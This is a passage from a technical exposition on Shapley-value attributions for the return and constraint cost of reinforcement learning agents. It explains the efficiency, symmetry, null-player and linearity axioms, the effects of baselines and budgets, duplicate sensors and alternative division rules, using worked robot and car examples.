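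Kim and colleagues use the two tools separately. An engineer can learn which water levels influenced a pump's voltage and which rewards the agent expects, but not which water levels contributed to which reward. Finding that out would require computing Shapley values for each component's return under a single policy. By linearity, the weighted sum of each feature's shares would then equal its share of the total return.

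## Efficiency: what the attributions add up to

Linearity relates a feature's attributions in different games. Efficiency concerns all the features in one game, whose attributions must add up to the value of the full coalition F minus the baseline:

Σ φ_i(v) = v(F) − v(∅).

The proof starts from a single joining order. If features 1, 2 and 3 join in that order, their marginal contributions add up to

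[v({1}) − v(∅)] + [v({1, 2}) − v({1})] + [v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 2})].

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only v({1, 2, 3}) − v(∅) is left. The same cancellation happens in every order and with any number of features. A Shapley value averages a feature's contributions over all orders, and since every order gives the same total, the Shapley values also add up to that total.

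With the two-sensor robot's linear penalty, the combined value rises from 0 with neither feature to 12 with both, and the attributions are 2 + 10 = 12. With the hinge penalty, it rises from 5 to 16, and the attributions are 1.5 + 9.5 = 11. The attributions add up to the change from the baseline, so the linear total matches the robot's actual value only because the baseline is zero. The robot's constraint cost falls from 20 when it is blind to 8 with both features, so the cost attributions add up to −12 rather than 8.

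*Feature Importance* (2023) questions the efficiency axiom on the grounds that importance need not be additive when features interact. For example, the robot avoids the fixed charge of 5 only if it has both sensors. Hiding either one brings back the full charge, so measuring importance by removal gives each sensor 5, for a total of 10. Measuring each sensor alone gives both zero, because neither avoids the charge without the other. Efficiency requires a total of 5, and the Shapley value gives each sensor half.

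An engineer deciding whether to remove a sensor needs to know the effect of removing it, not its Shapley value. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) divides a language model's choice between two products among the words of the prompt, and reports all three numbers side by side. In a question about flights, removing one price or travel time changed the answer by several times that item's Shapley value.

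### The baseline

In the outcome game, the baseline is the return the agent would get from a state if it could see nothing there. In the prediction game, it is the average estimate over all the states the agent visits. At the road-sign vehicle's second junction, the return is 9, the outcome baseline is 4 and the prediction baseline is 8.5. The attributions therefore sum to 5 in the outcome game and 0.5 in the prediction game.

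Changing the baseline changes every attribution. Suppose an engineer decides that a robot with no features should stand still, with a return and cost of 0, instead of driving blind. This changes only the empty coalition's value, which has weight 1/n in the Shapley formula, so lowering the baseline by some amount raises each feature's attribution by that amount divided by n.

| Robot with no features | Its cost | Cost share of distance | Cost share of direction | Total |
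|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives blind | 20 | −8 | −4 | −12 |
| Stands still | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The sensors now appear to cause cost instead of preventing it. Both rows are correct, because the sensors prevent collisions compared with driving blind, but compared with staying parked, they enable driving that leads to collisions. The return shares also rise, from −2 and 8 to 3 and 13. But the combined attributions at λ = 0.5 are still 2 and 10, because driving blind has a combined value of 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, the same as standing still. The combined figures alone therefore don't reveal that the baseline has changed.

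Changing how features are hidden usually affects other coalitions too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns that the choice of placeholder for hidden features can fundamentally change the attributions, and that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point.

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, found a large difference of this kind in a model of Boston house prices. The model predicted a price of 28.38 for one district and 13.43 for an artificial district with every feature at its average. When they replaced hidden features with those averages, the crime rate was the most important feature. When they instead averaged over real districts similar to this one on the known features, it was among the least important. They suspect that the crime rate ranked so high under the first method because of a combination of values unlike any in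 the data, for which the model predicted only 14.17. Both methods satisfy efficiency, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

### Attributions and the budget

Two robots can have identical cost attributions even when only one meets its budget. Suppose both have a budget of 10, but the second robot's cost is 5 higher than the first's for every coalition, perhaps because it works in a more crowded building.

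| | Neither | Distance only | Direction only | Both | Share of distance | Share of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot's cost | 20 | 12 | 16 | 8 | −8 | −4 |
| Second robot's cost | 25 | 17 | 21 | 13 | −8 | −4 |

The first robot is 2 under budget and the second is 3 over. Mase and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every coalition's value leaves the Shapley values unchanged, which is why the budget cancels out of the Shapley values for a linear penalty.

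A hinge penalty does not solve the problem. The sensors' shares of excess cost are −7 and −3 for the first robot and −8 and −4 for the second. The second robot breaks its budget, yet its sensors get more credit for preventing excess cost.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on training constrained agents from recorded data, notes that errors in a reward estimate do no harm as long as the estimate still ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate that is too low can make a policy unsafe. A constraint depends on the level of the cost, while attributions describe only differences in cost.

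The simplest remedy is to report the baseline and the budget with the attributions. Rearranging the efficiency axiom gives

K(F) − d = [K(∅) − d] + Σ φ_i(K).

For the first robot this is 10 − 8 − 4 = −2, and for the second it is 15 − 8 − 4 = 3. An engineer can see how far over budget each robot would be without its sensors, how much cost each sensor prevents, and whether the result is within budget.

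### Percentage shares

Because attributions have a fixed total, they can be presented as percentages, but these only make sense as shares when the attributions have the same sign. For the first robot's cost, the distance reading accounts for 67% of the total reduction and the direction reading for 33%. For the return, the attributions are −2 and 8 out of a total of 6, which gives −33% and 133%.

The percentages become more extreme as the total approaches zero. In state 2 of the small grid described earlier, where the agent should go north, the return is 6.83 with neither coordinate, 7 with x only, 6.5 with y only and 7 with both. The shares are about 0.33 for x and −0.17 for y, or 200% and −100% of the total. Shares of 2.1 and −2 would give 2,100% and −2,000%. If a slightly different set of simulated runs raised the first share to 2.2, the percentages would fall to 1,100% and −1,000%, although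 neither feature's influence had changed much. If the total is exactly zero, the percentages are undefined.

Mohammadi avoids negative percentages by dividing the absolute value of each attribution by the sum of all the absolute values. For one model's answer to the flight question, the two prices and two travel times together got 11.2%. These were 4 of the prompt's 49 pieces, so they would have got 8.2% if every piece had counted equally. The percentage also depends on how the analyst groups the words, because opposite effects within a group cancel, so Mohammadi lists the pieces behind each percentage. For the robot's return, this method gives 20% to distance and 80% to direction, but it doesn't show that the distance reading lowers the return.

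Ratios of Shapley values can be as misleading as percentages. *Feature Importance* asks whether a Shapley value ten times as large means that a feature is ten times as important. For the robot, the ratio depends on the baseline. The distance reading's cost share is twice the direction reading's if the blind robot drives, but only a third of it if the blind robot stands still.

### Averaging over many states

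An engineer who wants to know which features matter in general might average the attributions over all the states an agent visits. As explained earlier, this always gives zero in the prediction game. In symbols, with p(s) as the share of time the agent spends in state s,

Σ p(s) · P_s(C) = Σ p(s) · E[V̂(S) | S_C = s_C] = E[V̂(S)].

The average is the same for every coalition C, so each marginal contribution averages to zero. The same holds in the behaviour game.

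Efficiency alone shows only that the features' average attributions add up to zero, so one average could still be positive and another negative. Beechey and colleagues cite efficiency to explain the result, but their full proof uses the averaging step above to show that each average is zero.

Marginal averaging has the same problem if the hidden values come from the states being explained. Explaining state s with hidden values from s′, and then s′ with hidden values from s, gives each feature two equal and opposite attributions, which cancel in an average over all pairs of states. An average over selected states, such as those just before a collision, can be nonzero under either method.

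Outcome attributions need not cancel either, because their baseline is not an average of the agent's returns. The road-sign vehicle's return averages 8.5 over the two junctions, but its outcome baselines are 8 and 4, which average 6. Under conditional averaging, each of the two features accounts for half of the 2.5 difference. Beechey and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such averages are useful. Averaging can also hide the effects of a feature that prevents cost in some states and causes it in others.

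#### Averages of a learned cost estimate

The zero average matters most to an engineer who applies SHAP to a learned cost estimate and averages the attributions over a dataset. Suppose a car's estimated cost depends on its distance from traffic and its speed, which are independent. Suppose also that the four states below are equally common.

| State | Estimated cost | Share of distance | Share of speed |
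|---|---|---|---|
| Far, slow | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Far, fast | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Near, slow | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| Near, fast | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average ignoring signs | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Being near traffic adds 6 to the estimated cost, but the signed averages make it look as if neither feature matters. According to Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, the most common global summaries are the average absolute and average squared attributions.

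Averaging the absolute values of the attributions avoids the zero but loses efficiency. Here the average absolute attributions are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. The estimates differ from their average by −4, −2, 2 and 4, so 4 matches neither the mean difference of 0 nor the mean absolute difference of 3. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes the average absolute attribution as a heuristic and proposes SAGE, which defines a single game for the whole dataset.

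*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* uses a version of SAGE in which a coalition's value is minus the average squared error from predicting the model's output with only the coalition's features. The error is zero when every feature is known and equals the variance of the output when none is, so the attributions add up to that variance. In the car example, the squared error is 10 with neither feature, 1 with distance only, 9 with speed only and 0 with both. Distance gets an attribution of 9 and speed gets 1, which add up to 10.

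In this game, learning another feature never increases the squared error, so no attribution is negative. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that such values can be read as percentages of the variance. Distance gets 90%, compared with 75% under absolute values. But neither summary shows whether a feature raises or lowers cost, or whether the car is within its budget.

### When the total is right and the cost is wrong

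The proof of efficiency works for any set of numbers, including wrong ones. If a cost estimate is 5 too low in every state, its attributions are exactly those of an accurate estimate. If it is a third too low everywhere, every attribution shrinks by a third. An estimate that is too low only in dangerous states can do more damage. Suppose the true costs are those in the table above, but the car's estimate for the near, fast state is 6 instead of 9. The average estimate is then 4.25, and conditional averaging gives that state the following attributions:

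distance: ½(6.5 − 4.25) + ½(6 − 4.5) = 1.875

speed: ½(4.5 − 4.25) + ½(6 − 6.5) = −0.125.

The attributions add up to 1.75, which equals 6 − 4.25. But speed's attribution has changed from +1 to slightly negative, as if driving fast near traffic made the car safer.

Learned cost estimates are often too low during training. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared learned estimates with the average cost of 1,000 runs under the same policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low in several environments, for two training methods. When an agent exceeds its budget, training favours actions with low estimated costs, including some whose costs are underestimated, so dangerous states can look safe.

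Outcome attributions do not depend on a learned cost estimate, but they can still be wrong if the analyst simulates too few runs or the simulator leaves out a hazard. Checking that the attributions add up can reveal a mistake in the Shapley calculation, but not in the coalition values that went into it. Some approximation methods adjust their attributions to force the correct total, in which case the check reveals nothing. An engineer has to compare the costs with what happens in actual runs to find out whether they are right, as Gao and colleagues did.

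## Symmetry and the null player: equal credit and zero credit

Efficiency fixes only the total of the attributions. The two remaining axioms constrain individual shares. For any game v:

- Symmetry: if v(C ∪ {i}) = v(C ∪ {j}) for every coalition C that contains neither i nor j, then φ_i(v) = φ_j(v).
- Null player: if v(C ∪ {i}) = v(C) for every coalition C that does not contain i, then φ_i(v) = 0.

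Both properties follow from averaging marginal contributions over all joining orders. A null player's marginal contributions are all zero, so their average is zero. If features i and j are symmetric, swapping them turns each order into another equally likely one, and i's contribution in the first equals j's in the second, so their averages are equal.

The conditions depend only on the values of the game, so a feature can be a null player in one game and not in another. For example, at the road-sign vehicle's first junction, the arrow is a null player in the outcome game because either turn gives the same return, but it is not one in the behaviour game.

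Even a program that treats two inputs identically can produce an asymmetric game. Suppose a robot's estimated cost is the number of its two warning lights that are on. The lights are independent, with the front one on 10% of the time and the rear one 50%. When both are on, the estimate is 2, compared with an average of 0.6. An observer who sees only the front light expects 1.5, and one who sees only the rear light expects 1.1, so the front light gets 0.9 and the rear light 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi treat this kind of result as a failure of symmetry in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019). Janzing and colleagues disagree, because a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual total. Their answer reasonably explains why this estimate is high, but it will surprise an engineer who expects equal inputs to get equal credit.

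### Ties and zeros that depend on the penalty weight

The two-sensor robot meets the condition of each axiom at a particular penalty weight.

| Linear penalty | Neither | Distance only | Direction only | Both | Share of distance | Share of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| λ = 2.5 | −40 | −22 | −22 | −4 | 18 | 18 |

At λ = 0.25, the distance reading is a null player, so the axioms require its share to be zero, although it lowers the return by 2 and the cost by 8 in every coalition it joins. At λ = 2.5, the two readings are symmetric, so the axioms require equal shares, although distance mainly lowers the cost and direction mainly raises the return. Both results are correct for the combined game.

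This difference appears in the separate shares of return and cost but not in the combined figures. Distance has a return share of −2 and a cost share of −8, while direction has a return share of 8 and a cost share of −4.

Repeating the calculation at a second value of the weight λ reveals such coincidences. Suppose a feature changes the return by r and the cost by k when it joins some coalition, so its combined contribution is r − λk. If this is zero at two different values of λ, then r and k are both zero. A feature that is a null player at two weights is therefore a null player in both the reward game and the cost game. By the same argument, two features that are symmetric at two weights are symmetric in both games.

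A feature that is a null player in both games also has a zero combined share under a hinge or a fixed charge on average cost, since those penalties depend only on K(C). A penalty on individual runs can give such a feature a nonzero share. Suppose a robot's only sensor leaves the return and the average cost unchanged, but changes the cost from 8 in every run to 20 in 40% of runs and 0 in the rest. Its shares of return and cost are both zero. With a budget of 10 and λ = 0.5, however, a hinge on each run gives an average penalty of 2 with the sensor and none without it, so the sensor's combined share is −2.

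### Zero credit without a null player

A null player always gets zero, but a feature that gets zero need not be a null player. Suppose a robot with neither its map nor its position stays where it is and has no collisions. With only one of the two it sets off in the wrong direction and has one collision, and with both it has none. The costs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the map's share is

½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = 0.

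The position's share is also zero, yet each feature changes the cost in every coalition it can join. The fully informed robot would collide if it lost either one.

A Shapley value of zero is more informative in some games. If a coalition's value is the best accuracy achievable with its features, adding a feature never lowers that value. No contribution is then negative, so the average contribution is zero only if every contribution is zero. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) point out in *MinShap* that a Shapley value of zero in this setting implies that a feature adds nothing once all the others are known. This reasoning does not apply to SVERL's return and cost games. Their coalition policy imitates the agent and may use the visible features poorly, so revealing another feature can lower the return or raise the cost.

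#### Interaction values

One remedy is to report each feature's separate effect and their joint effect before the Shapley formula combines them. Here the map alone adds 1 to the cost, and so does the position alone. The cost with both is 0, so the joint term, which is the interaction measure from the discussion of hinges, is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. With two features, the Shapley value gives each one its own effect plus half the joint term, which is 1 − 1 = 0.

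With more features, every nonempty group A has a term of its own, which Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, use to analyse their estimates:

a_A = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) · v(B), summed over all subsets B of A.

A coalition's value is the baseline plus the terms a_A of all the groups A inside it. Each feature's Shapley value is the sum of a_A/|A| over the groups A that contain it, so the members of a group share its term equally.

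The joint terms can also explain a tie. In the combined game at λ = 2.5, the two readings have a joint term of −4 + 22 + 22 − 40 = 0, so each contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present. Two copies of one sensor would also tie, but with a large joint term, because the second copy adds no new information once the first is present.

Ten features have 1,023 terms, and reporting only the 10 single features and 45 pairs can miss effects that depend on three or more features. If a robot avoids a fixed cost only when it has all three of its sensors, every single and pair term is zero, and the entire effect is in the three-sensor term. Each joint term in the combined game is a linear combination of the matching return and cost terms, so opposite interactions in those two games can cancel.

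### Features the policy never reads

Under marginal averaging, a feature the policy never reads is a null player in the return, cost and combined games, because revealing it leaves the coalition policy unchanged. Under conditional averaging, it can still get credit if it is correlated with features the policy does read, as the road-sign example showed.

Giving half the credit to an unused copy of an input, as in the earlier example from Janzing and colleagues, does not violate the null-player axiom, because knowing the copy changes the value of the game. Janzing and colleagues accept that the axiom holds for the game, but object that people who explain a program care about the program. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same distinction with a separate axiom, Dummy, which requires zero credit for any feature whose value never affects the program's output. They trained a linear model on ten features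 of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the features, but conditional averaging gave nonzero attributions to the other seven as well.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) offers a weaker rule. It requires zero credit for a feature only when neither the model nor the data distribution depends on it, and equal credit for two features only when swapping them changes neither. The zero-credit requirement doesn't cover a correlated sensor that the model doesn't read, because the data distribution depends on that sensor.

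#### Two readings of "irrelevant"

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each reading suits a different purpose. Their example for judging relevance by the model is a bank that has to tell rejected applicants what to change. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. The test favours marginal averaging by design, because it changes the model's inputs directly and changing an unused input doesn't affect the prediction. But rejected applicants, too, can lower their predicted risk only by changing inputs the model uses.

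Their case for judging relevance by the data comes from cancer research. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model they fitted tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, so it can leave out a gene that affects the response. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one at each position in the list. Researchers choosing genes for further tests would not want to discard one because a particular model used a correlated gene instead.

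A safety engineer may need to check that a policy does not use a forbidden input, such as the identity of a pedestrian. If the calculation is exact, a nonzero share under marginal averaging proves that the policy uses the input. A share of zero does not prove that the policy ignores it, because effects can cancel, as they did for the map and the position. Under conditional averaging, even a nonzero share does not prove that the policy uses the input. But it can show that a sensor the policy ignores carries information about how to avoid harm, which is useful to an engineer designing the next version.

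Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a third reading: a feature is irrelevant if it has no connection with the quantity to predict. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Breakfast raises glucose but has no bearing on whether the patient has diabetes. Conditional averaging still gives a large breakfast a negative share of the predicted risk, because the meal offers another explanation for a high reading. A reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe avoid this by setting the other features by hand when they measure a feature's contribution, which gives breakfast no importance.

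Their correction suits a scientist looking for causes of diabetes better than an engineer deciding which sensors to keep. Suppose air temperature distorts a robot's distance readings. Temperature is unrelated to where the obstacles are, but a robot that measures it can correct the readings and avoid collisions, so the thermometer deserves a share of the reduction in cost.

#### When every feature looks the same

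Conditional averaging can also make features symmetric by accident. If every value in the data is unique, any one feature identifies the case. All nonempty coalitions then have the same value, so all features get equal shares. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data had this effect, giving body mass index and sex identical attributions.

A robot that records speed and distance to many decimal places would have the same problem. The usual solution is to count values within some tolerance of each other as matches, but someone has to choose the tolerance. Sundararajan and Najmi tried 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and got different attributions.

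### Duplicate sensors

Suppose a robot has a constraint cost of 20 without a distance sensor and 12 with one. The sensor's cost share is −8. If engineers add an identical sensor, the costs are 20 with neither, 12 with either and 12 with both, so each sensor's share is

½(12 − 20) + ½(12 − 12) = −4.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives the same example with two identical AI models as the players. Each gets half the credit, although either one is fully redundant.

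The equal split assumes conditional averaging, or a policy that can use either copy. If the policy reads only the first copy, marginal averaging gives that copy −8 and the other 0. Under conditional averaging, partial correlation has a weaker equalizing effect. In a linear example from Chen and colleagues, three independent features have shares of 1, 2 and 3. Correlation between the second and third brings their conditional shares closer together, and if the correlation were perfect, each would get 2.5.

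#### Rankings

Splitting credit among copies can reverse a safety ranking. In the two-sensor robot, distance has a cost share of −8 and direction has −4. The table shows what happens if the robot carries more distance sensors but behaves exactly as before.

| Distance sensors | Cost share of each | Cost share of direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | −4 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | −2.67 | −4 |

With three distance sensors, each ranks below the direction reading. An engineer who kept only inputs that prevent at least 3 units of cost would discard all three. The robot's cost would then rise from 8 to 16, over its budget of 10.

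*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also compares the Shapley value with the two alternatives from the discussion of efficiency. Both alternatives fail when two distance sensors are identical. Measuring each sensor alone gives −8 for each, which counts the same reduction twice. Removing one sensor at a time gives 0 for each, which misses the effect of removing both.

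Zheng and Raskutti want to identify redundant features, so they replace the average of a feature's marginal contributions in the Shapley formula with the minimum. In one of their examples, each of three features influences the next, and only the last influences the outcome directly. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, although the first two features add nothing once the third is known. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, showing that only the third is needed.

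Their method assumes that a feature which adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Constraint penalties can break this assumption. Under the fixed penalty of 5, the distance reading's smallest contribution is zero, yet the robot can't avoid the penalty without that reading.

Redundancy may also be deliberate. Suppose each distance sensor fails independently in 10% of runs, and the robot's cost is 12 if at least one sensor works and 20 if none does. Its expected cost is 12.8 with one sensor and 12.08 with two, so the backup reduces expected cost by 0.72. A cost game in which every visible sensor works leaves out this benefit.

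#### Groups of features

An engineer can avoid splitting credit among copies by treating them as a single player. The distance sensors then get −8 as a group, however many the robot carries, so adding copies doesn't change the ranking.

Adding up the copies' individual shares gives the same total as grouping them here only because distance and direction do not interact in the cost game. Zhao and colleagues note that the two methods generally differ, because grouping removes the coalitions that contain only part of a group. For example, with one distance sensor, distance and direction each get −2.5 from the fixed charge of 5. With two copies as separate players, a copy removes the charge only when it arrives after direction and before the other copy, which happens in one order out of six. Each copy therefore gets −0.83 and direction gets −3.33. The copies' shares add up to −1.67, whereas the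 group's share would still be −2.5.

Grouping makes sense for sensors that measure the same quantity and would be kept or removed together. It needs more care if the members serve different purposes, since a group's share does not show which of them prevents the cost. The engineer should also choose the groups before seeing the attributions, because splitting or merging inputs can change their ranking.

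### Asymmetric Shapley values

Symmetry requires duplicate features to share credit equally, even if one is computed from the other. Suppose a robot has a raw distance reading and a smoothed version of it, and either is enough to avoid 8 units of cost. The Shapley value gives each −4, but an engineer tracing the reduction to its origin may want to give the raw reading all the credit.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* drops the symmetry axiom for this purpose. The analyst gives the joining orders weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average a feature's marginal contributions. Efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom still hold, and equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. If the analyst allows only orders in which causes come before their effects, the raw reading gets −8 and the smoothed one gets 0. Putting effects first gives the smoothed reading −8 and the raw one 0, and measures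 what a cause adds once its effects are known.

The choice of orders can change a ranking considerably. In the paper's experiment on predicting income from census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary share, but it had the largest share when sex, age, race and native country came before features such as education and occupation. Sex helps to predict many of those later features, so they receive some of its credit when all orders count equally.

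A second experiment used the reverse order to test for discrimination in two artificial datasets of college admissions. In both, men got in more often than women, partly because men and women tended to apply to different departments. In one dataset, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. When department always came before gender, gender's share was zero in the dataset without referrals and nonzero in the other. An engineer could put obstacle distance before a robot's location to test whether location affects cost other than through that distance.

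#### The objection to fixing the order

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* that placing causes before effects can give the credit to the effects. Suppose the outcome is the product of two independent features, each with an average of zero. Knowing the first alone does not help predict the outcome, so the second gets all the credit, although both matter equally. If the outcome is instead the square of their sum, the second gets three times as much credit as the first.

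Whichever feature is added last gets the entire joint effect. This is harmless for duplicates, because the last one adds nothing, but it is a problem for features that are useful only together. Under the fixed charge of 5, adding distance first gives direction all the credit. For the robot with a map and a position, whichever is added first gets +1 and the other gets −1, although the two are symmetric.

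Kelen and colleagues recommend using the method with models that add up a separate function of each feature, and prove that it behaves well for these models under certain conditions. A linear penalty on the two-sensor robot is safe because the sensors do not interact, so every order gives the same shares. But a hinge makes the sensors interact, so the order matters. The shares of excess cost are −8 for distance and −2 for direction when distance comes first, but −6 and −4 when direction comes first.

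The method also depends on knowing the causal order, and its inventors warn that incorrect causal information would negate its benefits. In control tasks, features often influence each other. A car's speed changes its distance to the car ahead, and that distance affects its next speed. When two features influence each other or have a common cause, *Causal Shapley Values* allows both orders, and the result is again the ordinary Shapley values.

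The order is clearer when the robot's own software computes one feature from another, as with the smoothed distance. An engineer can specify only that part of the order in *shapr* and leave the remaining features unordered.

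## Why the four axioms fix one attribution, and what they leave open

The four axioms together allow exactly one set of shares for each game. The usual proof splits a game into pieces so simple that the axioms allow only one way to divide each. Without symmetry, an analyst can choose among many orders in which the features join, and different orders can give different shares.

### The proof with unanimity games

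For a nonempty group of features T, the unanimity game u_T is worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other coalition. Any game v equals its baseline plus a weighted sum of unanimity games:

v(C) = v(∅) + Σ a_T · u_T(C), summed over all nonempty groups T.

The weights a_T are the separate and joint terms from the discussion of interactions. We can find them by working up from the smallest groups. The weight of a single feature must be v({i}) − v(∅), the weight of a pair must be the difference between the pair's value and what its members explain separately, and so on up to the full set. Each weight has only one possible value, so every game has exactly one such sum.

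The two-sensor robot's hinge game is worth 5 with neither feature, 7 with distance, 15 with direction and 16 with both. Distance alone adds 2 and direction alone adds 10, which would bring the pair to 17. Its actual value is 16, so the joint term is −1:

v = 5 + 2 · u_{distance} + 10 · u_{direction} − 1 · u_{both}.

Under any rule that satisfies the four axioms, linearity makes a feature's share in v the sum of its shares in the pieces. The other three axioms determine those shares.

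- The constant 5 is the same for every coalition, so both features are null players and get 0.
- In 2 · u_{distance}, direction never changes the value and gets 0. By efficiency, distance gets the whole 2.
- In 10 · u_{direction}, distance gets 0 and direction gets 10 for the same reason.
- In −1 · u_{both}, the value falls by 1 only when both features are present. The features are symmetric, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency each gets −0.5.

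Distance therefore gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and direction gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, as in the earlier calculation with the Shapley formula.

The argument is the same for any number of features. In a_T · u_T, every feature outside T is a null player and all the features in T are symmetric, so each feature in T gets a_T/|T|. At most one rule can therefore satisfy the axioms, and the Shapley value does. Casajus (2012), in *Topics in Cooperative Game Theory*, gives this proof using only additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. The proof treats each a_T · u_T as a single game, with the weight included, so it never has to multiply a game's shares by a number.

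### A rule for each missing axiom

None of the four axioms is redundant, because for each one, some rule breaks it but satisfies the other three. Some of these rules agree with the Shapley value when there are only two features, so the comparison uses the earlier robot with a direction reading and two identical distance sensors, A and B. The robot avoids a fixed charge of 5 only if it has the direction and at least one distance sensor. A coalition's value in the game is the charge it saves, which is 5 if it meets this condition and 0 otherwise.

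| Rule | Direction | Sensor A | Sensor B | Total | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 5 | none |
| Equal division | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5 | null player |
| Fixed order (direction, A, B) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | symmetry |
| Banzhaf value | 3.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 6.25 | efficiency |
| Prenucleolus | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | linearity |

#### Equal division

Equal division gives every feature the same fraction of v(F) − v(∅). It is efficient, symmetric because all features get the same share, and linear because the total for the sum of two games is the sum of their totals. But it violates the null-player axiom because it gives credit to features that contribute nothing. With a linear penalty at λ = 0.25, the two-sensor robot's distance reading is a null player, but equal division gives it 4.5, half of the total.

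Beechey and colleagues remark that efficiency, linearity and symmetry are enough to derive the Shapley value, and that the null-player axiom follows from them. This is wrong, because equal division satisfies those three axioms but violates the null-player axiom. The mistake does not affect their framework, because they list all four axioms and the Shapley value satisfies them.

An example with two features shows what the other three axioms leave open. Suppose only distance matters and adds 1, and let t be direction's share. By efficiency, distance gets 1 − t. If instead only direction matters and adds 1, distance must get t, because the two features are symmetric in the sum of the two games and must have equal shares there. The axioms do not determine t, which is 0 under the Shapley value and ½ under equal division.

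Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, find the same kind of freedom with three or more players. They replace the null-player axiom with a weaker one. If a player is null in two games that have the same total, adding either game to a third must have the same effect on that player's share. The rules that satisfy this and the other three axioms are exactly the mixtures

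α · (equal division) + (1 − α) · (Shapley value),

where α can be any number. With α = ½, the hinge game gives 3.5 to distance and 7.5 to direction.

They object to the null-player axiom because it would justify giving unemployed people no share of national income, although need or membership in a society may also be grounds for a share. Sensors have no needs, so this objection is not a reason to give credit to a feature that contributes nothing.

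*Null, nullifying, or dummifying players* (Casajus and Huettner, 2013) describes another alternative, due to René van den Brink, which requires that a player get zero if every coalition containing it is worth zero. Such a player is called nullifying. Combined with efficiency, additivity and symmetry, this requirement leads to equal division.

The requirement does not suit safety features. Suppose a robot stays parked, at a cost of 0, without either of its two features, and drives, at a cost of 10, given only the direction of its goal. Given a warning light, it stays parked at a cost of 0, with or without the direction. The light is a nullifying player, so van den Brink's axiom gives it zero. The Shapley value gives it −5, because it prevents a cost of 10 when the direction is already known. An engineer would want the light to get that credit.

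#### Fixed orders and weights

A fixed joining order is an extreme case of asymmetric Shapley values, so it satisfies the other three axioms. But identical features can get different shares. In the table, sensor A gets the whole 5 only because it joins before B.

Casajus drops symmetry in another way, by giving each player a positive weight and splitting every joint term in proportion to the weights. If distance has a weight of 3 and direction a weight of 1, the hinge game's joint term of −1 is split into −0.75 for distance and −0.25 for direction, and their shares become 1.25 and 9.75. The axioms do not provide the weights, so the analyst has to justify them.

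#### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value is the unweighted average of a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other features. Direction adds 5 to three of the four coalitions it can join, so its value is 3.75. Each distance sensor adds 5 to only one of four, so its value is 1.25. The three values add up to 6.25, which is more than the 5 the robot saves. Rescaling them to 3, 1 and 1 would make them add up to 5, but the scaling factor differs from game to game, so the rescaled rule is not linear.

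Acharya and de Raaij (2026) point out in *Feature Attribution* that the Banzhaf value, as a plain average over coalitions, also depends almost entirely on medium-sized ones, whereas the Shapley value gives every size the same total weight. With 20 features, the coalition of all 19 others has a weight of 1/20 in the Shapley value and 1/524,288 in the Banzhaf value. That coalition shows what happens if one sensor fails and the rest still work, which safety engineers often want to know.

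#### The prenucleolus

A coalition's excess is its value above the baseline minus the sum of its members' shares, so a positive excess means the members get less than the coalition is worth on its own. The prenucleolus is the division of the total that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. In the example, direction and sensor A can save 5 without B, and direction and B can save 5 without A. The only way to leave neither pair short is to give direction the whole 5.

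Such a division belongs to the core, the set of divisions in which every coalition gets at least what it could earn alone. The Shapley value is outside the core here, since direction and sensor A together get 4.17 but could earn 5 alone. According to Acharya and de Raaij, the core always contains the Shapley value if a player's contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. That condition fails here because sensor A adds 5 to direction alone but nothing once sensor B has joined. If the players were companies, the pair might leave and keep its 5, but features cannot leave, so the Shapley value's position outside the core is a weak reason to prefer the prenucleolus for attribution.

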